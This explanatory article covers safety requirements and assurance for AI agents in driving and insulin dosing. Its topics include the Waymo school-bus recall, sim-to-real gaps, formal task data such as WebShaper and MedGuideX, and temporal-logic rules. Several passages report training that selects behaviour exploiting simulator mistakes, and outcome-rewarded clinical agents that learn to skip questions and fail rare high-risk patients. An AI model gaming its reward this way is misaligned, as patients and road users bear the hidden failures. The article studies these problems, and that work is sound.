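# Safety and Reliability Requirements for AI Agents in Medicine and Transport

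## What safety requirements are, and why synthetic training data complicates them

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out a sequence of actions, such as driving manoeuvres, drug doses or software calls. Some agents now act where an error can injure someone. The American company Waymo runs driverless cars, and researchers are training software to advise people with diabetes on their insulin. Whoever builds or licenses such a system has to decide how safe it must be, and then find out whether it is that safe. They usually do this using safety requirements, which are checkable statements of what a system must or must not do to keep the risk of a named harm acceptable. Engineers use the term "assurance" for the work of producing justified confidence that a system meets its requirements.

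Assurance is harder for AI agents than for a brake pedal because their behaviour comes from training rather than line-by-line instructions, and because much of that training uses synthetic data. Simulators or models produce this data, which includes artificial roads, artificial patients and machine-written tasks. Some researchers hope to make assurance easier by writing tasks and rules in a formal language, one with exact mathematical meaning, so that a machine can check whether the agent complied.

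Two requirements will serve as examples. A driverless car must stay stopped for a school bus whose red lights are flashing. An insulin-dosing agent must keep a patient's blood glucose from falling below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

### From a harm to a duty

Engineers define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and risk as severity combined with likelihood. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) takes this wording from a US military standard. The definition largely determines the order of work. Engineers identify a harm, estimate how severe and how frequent it is, decide what level of risk is acceptable, and then set a requirement for the system that keeps the risk at that level.

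For the bus, the harm is that a passing car hits a child who is crossing the road. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reports in *School-Transportation-Related Traffic Crashes* (2025) that crashes connected with school transport killed 79 pedestrians aged 18 or under between 2014 and 2023. About half were five to ten years old. School vehicles struck 43 of the 79, and other vehicles struck the remaining 36, or three to four children a year.

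Drivers illegally pass school buses far more often than they kill a child by doing so. School Transportation News' *Illegal school bus passing numbers indicate decrease still too many* reports that 101,334 bus drivers counted 56,024 illegal passes on a single day in the 2025–26 school year. The association of state officials behind the survey scaled this up to 38.4 million a year. Compared with the 36 deaths, that is roughly one child killed for every ten million illegal passes, and probably fewer, since some of the deaths may not have involved an illegal pass. A fleet of cars could therefore pass school buses illegally for years without killing anyone, and a developer who waited for a death would learn of the fault far too late. For this reason, the requirement applies to illegal passing itself.

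The international standard ISO 21448, which covers hazards from vehicle functions that work as designed but not well enough, makes this step arithmetical. As *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains, the standard splits the rate of harm into factors:

rate of harm = rate of the hazardous behaviour × P(exposure) × P(nobody can avert it, given exposure) × P(severe injury, given that nobody averts it)

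Dividing an acceptable rate of harm by the product of the three probabilities gives an acceptable rate for the behaviour itself, which testers can observe much sooner than the harm. For the bus, that product is about one in ten million. If a regulator would tolerate one such death per century from a driverless fleet, the acceptable rate would be 100,000 illegal passes a year across the fleet.

That answer is suspect, and its weak point is the middle factor. The one-in-ten-million figure comes from human drivers, who may pass a bus illegally but still brake when a child steps out. A car that fails to detect the bus because of a perception fault may fail to detect the child for the same reason. The factors are then no longer independent, and according to the paper, neglecting such dependencies threatens the result.

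Where numbers are lacking, carmakers sort hazards into classes. Under ISO 26262, the companion standard for malfunctions, analysts grade each hazardous situation by severity, by exposure (how often the situation comes up in normal use) and by controllability (whether the driver or the people at risk can avoid the harm). A fixed table turns the three grades into an integrity level, which sets how rigorous the development has to be. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for automating this analysis, includes a simple rule-based version that assigns the top severity grade whenever the other party is a pedestrian or cyclist, such as a child at a school bus.

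For driving in general, *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) argues that the realistic target for acceptable risk is to do better than good human drivers. For school buses, the average driver would be a poor standard, given 38.4 million violations a year, and the law sets a stricter one. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a signalling school bus and remain stopped, as the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, notes in its account of incidents in Austin. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo, also distinguishes failing to stop from failing to remain stopped, and the second failure turned out to matter.

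The insulin requirement went through the same steps, but doctors carried them out. Insulin lowers blood glucose, and too much of it causes hypoglycaemia. The American Diabetes Association's *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024) grades the harm in three levels. Below 70 mg/dL, a healthy person's body starts to react. Below 54 mg/dL, the brain begins to run short of glucose and the patient needs immediate treatment. At the third level, the patient needs another person's help, whatever the reading, and the episode can progress to seizure, coma or death. The frequency of hypoglycaemia is hard to measure because most studies count hospital and emergency visits, which miss nearly all the milder episodes and many severe ones. A sensor on the skin, by contrast, can give a glucose reading every few minutes.

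The association accepts some time below 70. It recommends that people wearing such a sensor spend less than 4% of their time there, which is just under an hour a day, and less than 1% below 54. For older adults, the limit below 70 is 1%. The requirement "keeps glucose from falling below 70" is therefore incomplete without a percentage, a time window and a description of the patient.

### Tasks, rules and the conditions they assume

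A demand for zero hypoglycaemia would favour an agent that never gave insulin, which would slowly ruin the patient's eyes, nerves and kidneys. In the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, which the association cites, intensive treatment cut the rate of those complications by 50–76%, but trials of tight control have also found more hypoglycaemia. The agent therefore needs two specifications. A task specification defines what counts as completing the task, which for most adults means keeping glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for more than 70% of the time. A safety specification defines what must never happen, or must always hold, while the agent does the task.

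Task goals can conflict with safety rules. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its stop arm. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, and afterward the software sometimes classed the waiting car as an obstruction and moved it. Keeping out of a bus's way is a sensible task goal, but here it overrode the safety rule to wait for the bus. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, which is about what one would expect from the ratio of passes to deaths.

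Verification checks whether a system satisfies its written specification, and validation checks whether the system and its specification do what is needed in real use. An insulin agent that limits every patient to 3% of the time with glucose below 70 mg/dL passes verification against the 4% limit. The same agent fails validation for an 80-year-old, for whom the limit is 1%.

That example also shows why a requirement means little without its operating domain, the conditions in which a system may act. For a vehicle, these include roads, weather and speeds; for a medical agent, they include patients, illnesses and settings. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) identifies eight hazards for driverless vehicles in a depot by asking what would follow if each function were lost, did too much or too little, or worked only intermittently, as when a car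 stops for a bus and then sets off again. It rates the hazards separately for speeds under 10 mph and for 10–25 mph, and for yards with and without restrictions on pedestrians. Below 10 mph the vehicle stops within 10 metres and an impact is mild, but at 25 mph the same fault can kill. Narrowing the domain is often the easiest safety measure, but the evidence the developer then collects holds only inside that domain.

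### Why developers use synthetic data

A simulator is a program that imitates how some part of the world behaves, and the records of its runs can serve as training data. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) lists the reasons for using such data: real data are expensive to collect, privacy rules and safety concerns restrict access to them, and people have to label them by hand. A simulator labels its own output, so one team described in the paper could use the driving simulator CARLA to produce labeled images of rare street objects such as fire hydrants.

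Developers in medicine and transport use synthetic data mainly because the real situations they need are rare or dangerous. A developer can simulate a child behind a bus ten thousand times in an afternoon, but no one would stage that on a street. Test driving before release also cannot cover every situation, because serious accidents are rare relative to the distance developers can feasibly drive. The ethical bar is higher still in medicine, where an agent cannot be allowed to learn by trial and error on patients. Privacy is a further reason, and *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) notes that real consultations are hard to obtain. Medical schools have long paid actors to play patients, but actors are expensive to recruit and train, so developers now also use language models in the role.

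### Testing an agent on the simulator that trained it

Suppose every school bus in a simulator folds in its stop arm after twenty seconds. An agent trained there can learn to wait for the arm, as intended, or to wait twenty seconds. Either habit would score perfectly in training and in any number of tests that use the same simulator. But if a real driver takes four minutes to load a child in a wheelchair, an agent that learned to wait twenty seconds would drive on while the arm is still out.

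An agent's real performance equals its simulated performance minus the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how it does in simulation and how it does in the world. More tests in the simulator make the estimate of simulated performance more precise, but not the estimate of the gap. Training also makes the gap larger than chance alone would, because it selects whatever behaviour scores highest, and a behaviour that exploits a mistake in the simulator may score very high. *The Synthetic Mirror* (Momha, 2025), a policy essay that reports no experiment of its own, calls the result "artificial confidence", meaning excellent scores that do not carry over to real performance. It calls the underlying problem a "verification gap", but in the terms above it is a validation gap, since the agent does meet its specification inside the simulator.

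In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained agents to manage insulin, using eight algorithms designed to respect safety limits while learning. Each agent practised on a single simulated patient and was then tested on nine others. The criteria included keeping glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL more than 80% of the time and scoring below 5 on a risk index that penalises low glucose most. One algorithm did badly on every patient. The other seven met both criteria on the patient they had trained on, with 83–89% of the time in range, but on average missed both on the unseen patients, with 74–78% in range.

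The team made the extreme choice to train on one patient because individual data are scarce, and training on a wider range of patients would presumably shrink the drop. The unseen patients' averages still meet the diabetes association's 70% goal, though an average can hide one person who spends hours with blood sugar too low. More importantly, all the patients came from the same family of simulators, so the ten-point drop is only between simulated patients. The drop for real patients remains unmeasured, and there is no reason to think it is smaller.

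Singh's (2026) *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* suggests that a more accurate simulator would not reliably solve the problem. Singh studied a neural network that predicts a four-legged robot's next movement and so can stand in for physics during training. Singh made 18 adjusted copies of the network, all of which predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead. Singh then trained a walking controller inside each copy and ran it in a separate physics program, where 13 of the 18 controllers failed. The study covers one robot on flat ground with no hardware, so the proportion means little for cars or pumps. But it shows that a simulator can improve on a seemingly sensible accuracy check and get worse at training controllers that work outside it.

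Simulated people raise the same difficulty for agents that talk. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK a medical scenario and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Language models that received the full scenario named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, partly because they left out symptoms. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated ones, the scores rose and correlated only weakly with the human results. The models tested (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old now, and newer ones may well get more information from a vague patient, but the finding about simulated users is more worrying because it concerns the test method.

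The choice of simulated patient can greatly change a model's score. In *VeriSim* (2026), the medical model Meditron-70B fell from 78.4% to 62.8% diagnostic accuracy when the simulated patients communicated less clearly, and the smaller BioMistral-7B fell from 64.2% to 41.8%. Simulated patients also tend to inflate scores. *PSI-Bench* (2026) reports that those used for counselling systems can be too cooperative and improve too fast.

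Simulation is still useful. An agent that runs past a simulated bus has a fault worth fixing, so failures in a decent simulator are informative even when successes are not. Skills learned in simulation can also transfer to the real world. Liu and David describe a robotic hand that OpenAI trained in simulation while randomly varying the size, weight and friction of the objects, and the skill carried over to a physical hand. But confirming this required testing the physical hand, and the evidence for any agent's safety must likewise include some from a source that was not used to train it.

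### The chain of evidence

For a car or an insulin agent, the evidence runs roughly in this order, from the written rule to monitored use.

1. People write the task and the safety rule precisely enough for a machine to judge each attempt. "Stays stopped" needs a start, an end and a definition of stopped.
2. A separate program can check each action the agent proposes and block those that break a rule. Engineers call this runtime enforcement. It needs a correct rule and a correct reading of the situation.
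3. If the agent trained in a simulator, somebody has to show that the simulator deserves trust for this particular purpose. This is simulator credibility, and most of the circularity has to be dealt with here.
4. For some networks, mathematicians can prove that no input within a stated range produces a forbidden output.
5. Testers count failures over many trials. The rarer the failure, the more trials they need.
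6. Medical agents then face patients and clinicians in studies, beginning where a mistake can do little damage.
7. After release, the developer watches for failures that earlier steps missed. Waymo's field monitoring picked up the first known case of the school bus fault on 22 September 2025, about a month after the release that introduced it.
8. A safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, ties all this to a claim that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

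## Formal task descriptions as a source of training data

*WebShaper* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a paper about searching the web, clearly states the belief that formal task descriptions make agents safer. Published in July 2025 by a team at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, it presents a method for producing training questions in bulk. In a closing appendix on the method's wider uses, Tao, Wu and colleagues argue that a formal model of a task acts as a "specification" for the training data, "reducing noise and ensuring consistency", and they call this critical for applications such as autonomous systems and medical AI.

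Tao and colleagues did not test their method in medicine or transport. Their agents look up facts online, and the paper's worked examples concern football players and archaeology articles. The researchers later presented the method at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026.

A formal task description constrains the training data, so that each question has the structure its makers intended and the recorded answer fits the question, but it does not limit what the agent later does. Liu and David describe vehicle controllers that learned, in CARLA, to navigate efficiently along predetermined routes. Such a route is an exact task description, yet a car could complete it perfectly while passing stopped school buses. Formal safety rules, which do constrain conduct, are a different technique.

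The second benefit claimed in the appendix matters more for safety. Developers with a formal description can generate any combination it allows, however rare, as often as they like. Whether this works depends on how they generate the combinations.

### How WebShaper builds a question

Developers of search agents usually collect web pages first and then have a language model write questions about them. Tao and colleagues argue that the model may misread how the facts connect, which leads to wrong answers, and that the collected pages tend to resemble each other. Their method instead fixes the logical structure of a question first and then searches for facts to fill it.

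The shape comes from set theory. A relation R is a set of pairs, such as every pair of a person and the year of that person's birth. For any set of entities V, the "knowledge projection" R(V) is everything that R links to a member of V:

R(V) = { u : for some v in V, (u, v) or (v, u) is in R }

If R is "born in" and V is the years 1990 to 1999, then the projection R(V) is everyone born in the nineties. Two operations combine projections. A union loosens a condition (played in 2004 or 2005), and an intersection tightens it (played in 2004 and born in the nineties). V can also be the result of another projection, so a question can require several steps.

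The definition ignores the order within each pair. This is harmless when pairs link people to years, but for a relation such as "taught" it returns a person's teachers and students together.

The paper's running example asks which players, born in the 90s, played in the 2004–05 season for an East German football team that dates from 1966. WebShaper writes this as a list of triplets, with T for the unknown players and X for the unknown team:

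- [T, playIn, X]
- [T, playAt, 2004_05]
- [T, bornIn, 90s]
- [X, foundIn, 1966]
- [X, isA, East German football team]

An agent solves it from the bottom up. The last two triplets contain only one unknown, the team, and their intersection identifies it as Berliner FC Dynamo. Putting the team into the first triplet gives its players, and the remaining two conditions narrow the list.

A second agent, the Expander, makes the question harder by replacing a known value at the edge of the puzzle with a new sub-question. For example, it could replace 1966 with an unknown year Y and add a triplet stating that England won the men's football World Cup in Y. The final answer stays the same, but the solver needs an extra search. Repeating this layer by layer avoids two faults that Tao and colleagues find in older methods. One is padding, clues that link two things the solver already knows, such as the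 fact that Dynamo Berlin plays in Berlin. The other is the shortcut, a clue attached directly to the answer, which lets the solver guess without working through the chain.

The starting questions came from random walks through linked Wikipedia articles. A language model wrote a question from each walk, and an agent tried each question five times. The team kept the roughly 18,000 questions that the agent got right at least once.

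### Who checks the formula

In principle, a machine can confirm the answer to a formal question by calculation. WebShaper does not do this, because there is no complete table of who played where. Instead, a language model called QwQ checks whether the sub-question is too easy, by trying to answer it directly, and whether the hidden value is the right type of thing. Tao and colleagues state that this second check does not establish whether the value is correct. For example, if the Expander had written "the year Brazil won its third World Cup", which is 1970, when the intended year was 1966, the check would pass because both are years, but the question would point to the wrong team.

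A later filter catches some of these errors. An agent built on QwQ attempts each finished question five times, and another model keeps only the attempts that reach the recorded answer without faulty tool calls. Broken questions mostly fail this filter, but so do sound questions that are too hard for QwQ. About 5,000 successful attempts remained for training.

The football example also shows how a formula and its English version can fail to match. The set-theory formula gives the founding year as 1996, but the question and the triplets give 1966. The formula also covers births from 1900 to 1999, while the English question has "90s". A player born in 1990 turned 15 in 2005, so the English question probably has no answer, while a squad of adults matches the formula. These are slips in an illustration and may not reflect the quality of the dataset. But a formal language provides no check that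 the right thing was formalised, and either slip in a dosing rule could hurt a patient.

### What the formal questions gained

The model first learned to imitate the successful attempts through supervised training. Then, in reinforcement learning, it tried each question eight times, and the training algorithm made the better attempts more likely.

Tao and colleagues compared datasets after the supervised stage alone. They drew 5,000 examples from WebShaper and from each of three other datasets, trained three of Alibaba's models on each set, and tested them on the lookup questions in GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. The reported percentages are consistent with a test of 103 questions (39 easy, 52 medium and 12 hard), so they can be converted to whole numbers of questions.

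| Base model | WebShaper | Best rival dataset | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 43.6% (45 questions) | 39.8% (41) | 4 questions |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 45.6% (47) | 44.6% (46) | 1 question |
| QwQ-32B | 53.3% (55) | 45.6% (47) | 8 questions |

If a model has a 45% chance of answering each of 103 questions correctly, its score will vary by about five questions from luck alone. The middle gain is therefore indistinguishable from zero, and the other two are suggestive. WebShaper beat all three rivals on all three models, which is unlikely to be entirely due to chance, although the nine comparisons are far from independent because they use the same 103 questions. On the 12 hardest questions, the three models trained on WebShaper solved two, none and two.

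Rival datasets differ from WebShaper in many ways besides the formal language, so ablations, which remove one component and keep the rest, are more informative than comparisons with those datasets. In one ablation, the Expander worked in ordinary English instead of triplets. The same three models were retrained, and all three performed better with the formal version. In another, the Expander kept the triplets but expanded each question as a simple chain, and all three models performed better with the layer-by-layer version. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from the shape of the questions, which the formal language makes easier to control.

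Reinforcement learning then raised the two Qwen models' scores to 52.4% and 60.1%, a bigger improvement than the choice of dataset had made. This supports the two-stage recipe, but it is weak evidence for formal tasks because the team did not run the same stage on the rival datasets.

Formal structure probably gives cleaner and more varied questions, and models trained on them answer somewhat better. Most of the questions are about sports, politics and entertainment, where a wrong answer is much less likely to injure someone than in medicine or transport.

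### Turning medical guidelines into programs

Clinical guidelines are already close to a formal language because they tell doctors what to do under stated conditions. *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) converts such guidelines into short computer programs and uses the programs to write training questions. This goes further than WebShaper's triplets because the programs can be run on a patient's details to calculate the recommendation, so no model is needed to judge whether the answer is right.

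The team started with 37,970 documents and kept 841, of which 607 came from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the rest from the medical database PubMed. A language model extracted 4,750 candidate recommendations from them. Removing near-duplicates and those without a clear condition and action left 3,796. The team turned each into a decision tree with tests such as "age at least 65" or "eGFR below 30" (eGFR is an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood). Another check by a language model passed 2,800 trees, and 2,793 of those became working programs.

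To illustrate what the programs produce, suppose a guideline sets a drug's full dose at 100 mg, halves it for patients aged 65 or over, and halves it again if eGFR is below 30.

A factual question gives all the details needed to determine the dose. For example, a 70-year-old with an eGFR of 25 gets 25 mg. A counterfactual question hides one detail and changes another. For example, if a 50-year-old gets 50 mg under the rule, what would the dose be at 70? The model must first infer that the patient has poor kidney function, since age cannot explain the halved dose. It then changes the age, keeps kidney function the same, and arrives at 25 mg. The team produced 4,963 factual questions and 5,028 counterfactual ones, and kept a counterfactual only if the change altered the recommendation.

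The sampling also had to cover every decision condition in each tree, and it kept "no diagnosis" answers from dominating the data. This control over sampling is the strongest argument for formal tasks in a safety setting, because a rare and dangerous branch gets as many examples as training needs. However, the sampling covers only branches that somebody wrote down, and the examples are only as accurate as the language model's transcription of those branches. If the language model misread "below 30" as "below 60", the program would run without error and mislabel every affected question.

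Shen and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models on the mixture, then applied reinforcement learning with the factual questions, scoring each answer against the program's output. They tested the models on four benchmarks that were not used to build the questions: published case reports (MedCaseReasoning), US licensing-exam questions (MedQA), hospital records of acute abdominal disease (MIMIC-CDM-FI), and emergency-department visits (ER-Reason). The larger model, with nine billion parameters, improved on all four.

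| Benchmark | Before | After | Errors corrected | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCaseReasoning | 32.7% | 41.4% | 133 | 55 |
| MedQA | 73.2% | 80.1% | 110 | 22 |
| MIMIC-CDM-FI | 81.6% | 85.2% | 42 | 6 |
| ER-Reason | 25.7% | 28.7% | 40 | 10 |

This result is much firmer than the GAIA result because it rests on more than 4,000 test cases and far more corrections than new errors. The size of the gain may be inflated, however, because the team chose its training recipe and final model using MedCaseReasoning and MedQA, the two benchmarks that improved most. The 3-point gains on the other two are probably a better guide to the gain in a new setting.

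Training MedGuideX's base model on the raw guideline text lowered its average score from 53.3% to 48.5%, so exposure to guidelines alone did not help. This doesn't show how much the executable form contributes, because that model practised reproducing text, while MedGuideX practised answering questions like those in the benchmarks. A closer comparison began from the same supervised training as MedGuideX but used a language model to judge whether the reasoning followed the guideline. It averaged 56.2%, against almost 59% for MedGuideX, so running the program seems to add two or three percentage points over using a language model's judgement.

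### Where guidelines resist formalisation

A program returns one answer by one path, but clinical practice often allows several. In *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, Bhatt and Zitnik (2026) tested the effect of training a model on the written path as well as the answer, using a cancer benchmark with guideline paths marked for each case. Training on answers alone gave an accuracy of 78.0 and a guideline adherence of 53.1. Adding the paths raised adherence to 71.3 but lowered accuracy to 64.0.

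They attribute the loss partly to a "path–answer gap". A guideline path can be valid but end at a test or an eligibility criterion when the question was what to do for this patient. They address this by comparing the model's reasoning with several plausible paths and giving credit for a good path only if the final answer is also correct. This method reached 82.5 for accuracy and 73.5 for adherence, so the conflict is avoidable. However, it compares paths by counting shared words, so it can fail to recognize two phrasings of the same clinical step.

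*Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) observes that treatment planning has no exact verifier like those in programming and mathematics. An oncologist's chosen plan is evidence of a reasonable decision, but another plan may have been just as defensible. The paper scores the agent during training against the oncologist's documented plan and reasoning, which is a sensible substitute but lacks the guarantee of correctness that makes formal tasks attractive.

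### Better answers and fewer harmful errors

Neither WebShaper nor MedGuideX measured how often its agent makes a harmful mistake. Accuracy is a poor substitute because it counts every error equally. Across the four medical benchmarks, MedGuideX corrected 325 of the base model's errors and introduced 93 new ones. If 5% of the corrected errors and 20% of the new ones were dangerous, training would have removed about 16 dangerous errors and added about 19, making the model more accurate but also more dangerous. There is no particular reason to expect those percentages, but the results don't rule them out.

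The physician study in the same paper cannot settle it either. Two doctors compared explanations from MedGuideX and OpenAI's GPT-5.0 on 30 cases, and preferred MedGuideX in 93 judgements to 28, with 39 ties. The team had picked only cases in which both models reached the right diagnosis, which was a fair way to isolate the quality of the reasoning but excluded every wrong diagnosis. Shen and colleagues call for safety evaluation before any clinical use.

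*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measures harm directly. Its test uses 100 consultations in which a general doctor had written to a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 reworded variants. Three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions on a nine-point scale by how much it would help or hurt the patient. An AI system can therefore fail by recommending something harmful or by leaving out something important. An error counts as severe only if all three raters agreed that it was.

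Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error. Doing nothing would have led to such an error in 37% of cases, so withholding advice can also cause harm. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, but the true share may be lower because the automatic grader often marked an action as missing when the model had only implied it.

A MedGuideX question names the relevant variables and asks for one recommendation. The model practises applying a rule to facts it already has, but gets little practice at noticing that it should have asked about the kidneys. Such training could plausibly reduce wrong applications of a guideline without reducing omissions, the more common kind of severe error. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) reports a related weakness in conversations covering 6,632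 safety-critical recommendations, where models recognised the relevant guideline more often than they followed it.

Training on clean data can also give a model unsafe habits. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade the answers in a popular set of 100,000 medical questions and answers, and it rated only 27.7% as relatively safe for patients. They then scored medical ability and patient safety on separate tests, and found a trade-off between the two when training gave more weight to safety-oriented examples. On a sample, clinicians agreed with the automatic safety grades 88.8% of the time. The training did not use formal tasks, but the formal-task studies lack separate scores like these.

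*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) comes closest to directly testing whether precise task descriptions are enough for reliability. It introduces three small simulators, for repeat prescriptions, urgent diagnosis and dose adjustment. Each simulator exactly specifies the patient's hidden condition, the penalty for each question the agent asks and the value of each final action, and the best possible strategy can be computed.

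Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the outcome often raised the average score, but it also taught agents to commit too early, sometimes after a single question, and to fail on rare high-risk patients. In one simulated case of dangerous abdominal pain, the best strategy gathers four findings before ordering emergency treatment, but the outcome-trained agent stopped after one. This happens because each question is penalized and most patients are not emergencies, so an agent that skips questions scores slightly higher on nearly all patients and much lower on a few.

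Rewarding each question that reduced uncertainty about the patient improved diagnostic results in all three training runs and avoided the collapse on high-risk cases. A version that trained exploration separately did even better on high-risk patients at its best point, but it asked too many questions in mild cases, and its advantage had disappeared by the end of training. Murphy and Saenz also found that reinforcement learning did not reliably repair a rare dangerous situation that was missing from the earlier supervised examples. That finding supports MedGuideX's requirement to cover every branch, and makes any branch missing from the guideline programs more worrying.

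The diagnostic test set contains only two high-risk cases, so the size of these effects is very uncertain. The mechanism is plausible even without this evidence. Training on a formal task description makes an agent better at whatever the description rewards, so rare harms need explicit weight in both the reward and the test.

A cleaner test of the original claim would be to train one base model on formal tasks and an identical copy on informal tasks, then count each model's severe errors on cases like those in NOHARM. The best system on NOHARM had a severe error rate of 2.9%. At that rate, 100 consultations would yield about three severe errors, too few to tell the two models apart.

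## Writing safety rules in formal logic

A safety rule limits what an agent may do while it pursues the goal in its task description. Most safety rules concern time. For example, a patient's glucose must always stay above a set level, and a car must wait until a signal ends. Temporal logic suits such rules because it adds words like "always" and "until" to ordinary logic and gives each an exact meaning. Once a rule is in this form, a program can check any recorded drive or glucose history against it, and other software can block actions that would break it.

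### Always, eventually and until

The simplest version, linear temporal logic, treats behaviour as a sequence of moments, called a trace. At each moment some basic statements are true, such as "the car is stopped" or "the signal is on". Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, use the standard operators:

- "Always P" means that P is true at every moment.
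- "Eventually P" means that P is true at some moment.
- "P until Q" means that Q becomes true at some moment, and P is true at every moment before that.
- "P weak-until Q" drops the demand that Q ever happens. If it never does, P must stay true to the end.

Suppose the school bus's signal stays on for 60 seconds. Car A stops but drives on after 20 seconds. Car B waits for the full minute. Car C also waits, but its recording ends after 30 seconds, while the lights are still flashing. Car D never stops.

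| Rule | Car A | Car B | Car C | Car D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eventually stopped | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Always: if stopped with the signal on, then stopped until the signal is off | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| The same rule with weak-until | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Eventually stopped, and the weak-until rule | fail | pass | pass | fail |

Car A passes the "eventually stopped" rule, even though it did what Waymo's cars did before the December 2025 recall. The plain "until" rule correctly fails car A but wrongly fails car C, because the signal never turns off during car C's recording. Car D passes both "until" rules because they apply only to cars that have stopped, and car D never stops. Only the combination in the last row gives the correct result for all four cars.

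Even that combination has gaps. A car that passes the bus and stops at the next traffic light has "eventually stopped". A better first half would require that, whenever the signal comes on ahead, the car does not draw level with the bus until it has stopped or the signal has gone off. A car two metres from the bus when the signal comes on cannot obey that, so the rule also needs a condition about braking distance. People who write formal rules tend to find such gaps one at a time, usually by thinking of another case that the rule handles wrongly.

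### The numerical margin

Signal temporal logic applies the same operators to measured quantities and lets the writer attach time limits, as in "eventually within 15 minutes". It also gives each trace a number, called robustness, for how comfortably the trace satisfies the rule or how badly it breaks it. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, give the calculation, which in its standard form works like this:

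- The margin of "glucose ≥ 70" at one moment is glucose minus 70.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest margin over time, and "eventually" takes the largest.
- For "P until Q", consider each moment at which Q might arrive. Take the smaller of Q's margin at that moment and P's lowest margin before it. The answer is the largest of these values.

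Suppose a glucose sensor gives readings of 110, 92, 78, 64, 71 and 88 mg/dL, five minutes apart. The margins against 70 are 40, 22, 8, −6, 1 and 18. The margin for the rule "always at least 70" is the smallest of these, −6, so the readings violate the rule by 6 mg/dL. They satisfy a looser rule, "whenever glucose is below 70, it is back to at least 70 within 15 minutes", because the reading after 64 is 71.

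A margin is more useful than a true-or-false result for software that has to choose an action. If every available plan breaks a rule, the result is "false" for all of them, but their margins show which plan comes closest to complying.

But the standard margin ignores duration. Glucose that touches 64 for five minutes and glucose that stays at 64 for five hours both score −6. Halder and colleagues propose a measure that combines the size of a violation with its timing. For driving software, the benchmark *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) scores a car's clearance from other vehicles by its worst moment, and offers an alternative that adds up every shortfall along the route. A car that is always slightly too close scores better on the worst-moment measure than a car that is much too close once, but can score worse on the sum.

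"Always" and "eventually" can't express the American Diabetes Association's limit of less than 4% of the time below 70 mg/dL, because neither operator measures how long a condition lasts. Signal temporal logic as Halder and colleagues define it allows a basic statement to be any calculation on the whole trace, so the writer can calculate 4 minus the percentage of readings below 70 and require the result to be positive. The logic then contributes very little, because the requirement is in the arithmetic. Errors will also be in the arithmetic, for example in how it counts the hours when the sensor was off.

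### Ranking rules that conflict

Chang and colleagues describe two incidents in which a car could not follow every rule. A Waymo car swerved out of its lane to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it, and a Tesla drove into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. Each car broke one rule to follow another. The Tesla's choice is much harder to defend, but a plain list of rules does not distinguish the two cases.

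A rulebook combines a set of rules with a statement of which outrank which, though some pairs may have no ranking. Chang and colleagues turn a rulebook into a score by giving each rule a weight of 2 to the power of the number of rules below it. In their example, "no collision" outranks three rules and weighs 2³ = 8. The next rule outranks two and weighs 4. The bottom two, one of which is clearance on the right, outrank nothing and weigh 1 each. A car that collides and also passes too close on the right gets an error value of 2³ + 2⁰ = 9. Breaking all three lesser rules adds up to only 6, so no combination of them can outweigh a collision.

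This score ignores severity, so a scrape and a high-speed crash both get an 8. Chang and colleagues therefore give each of their 19 driving rules a separate violation score. For a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, the score adds together the kinetic energy the car loses and the kinetic energy the person gains.

The usual alternative is to multiply each violation by a weight and add the results. Halder and colleagues argue that good weights vary greatly between situations and are easy to misread. They instead rank the rules in a strict order, so that software compares two manoeuvres on the most important rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie. To make this fast, they round each violation to a coarse level and combine the levels into one number. With three rules and four levels each (0 to 3), a manoeuvre that causes no collision but leaves its lane at level 2 and loses time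 at level 3 scores 0 × 16 + 2 × 4 + 3 = 11. A manoeuvre with a level-1 collision and no other fault scores 16, so the software prefers the first.

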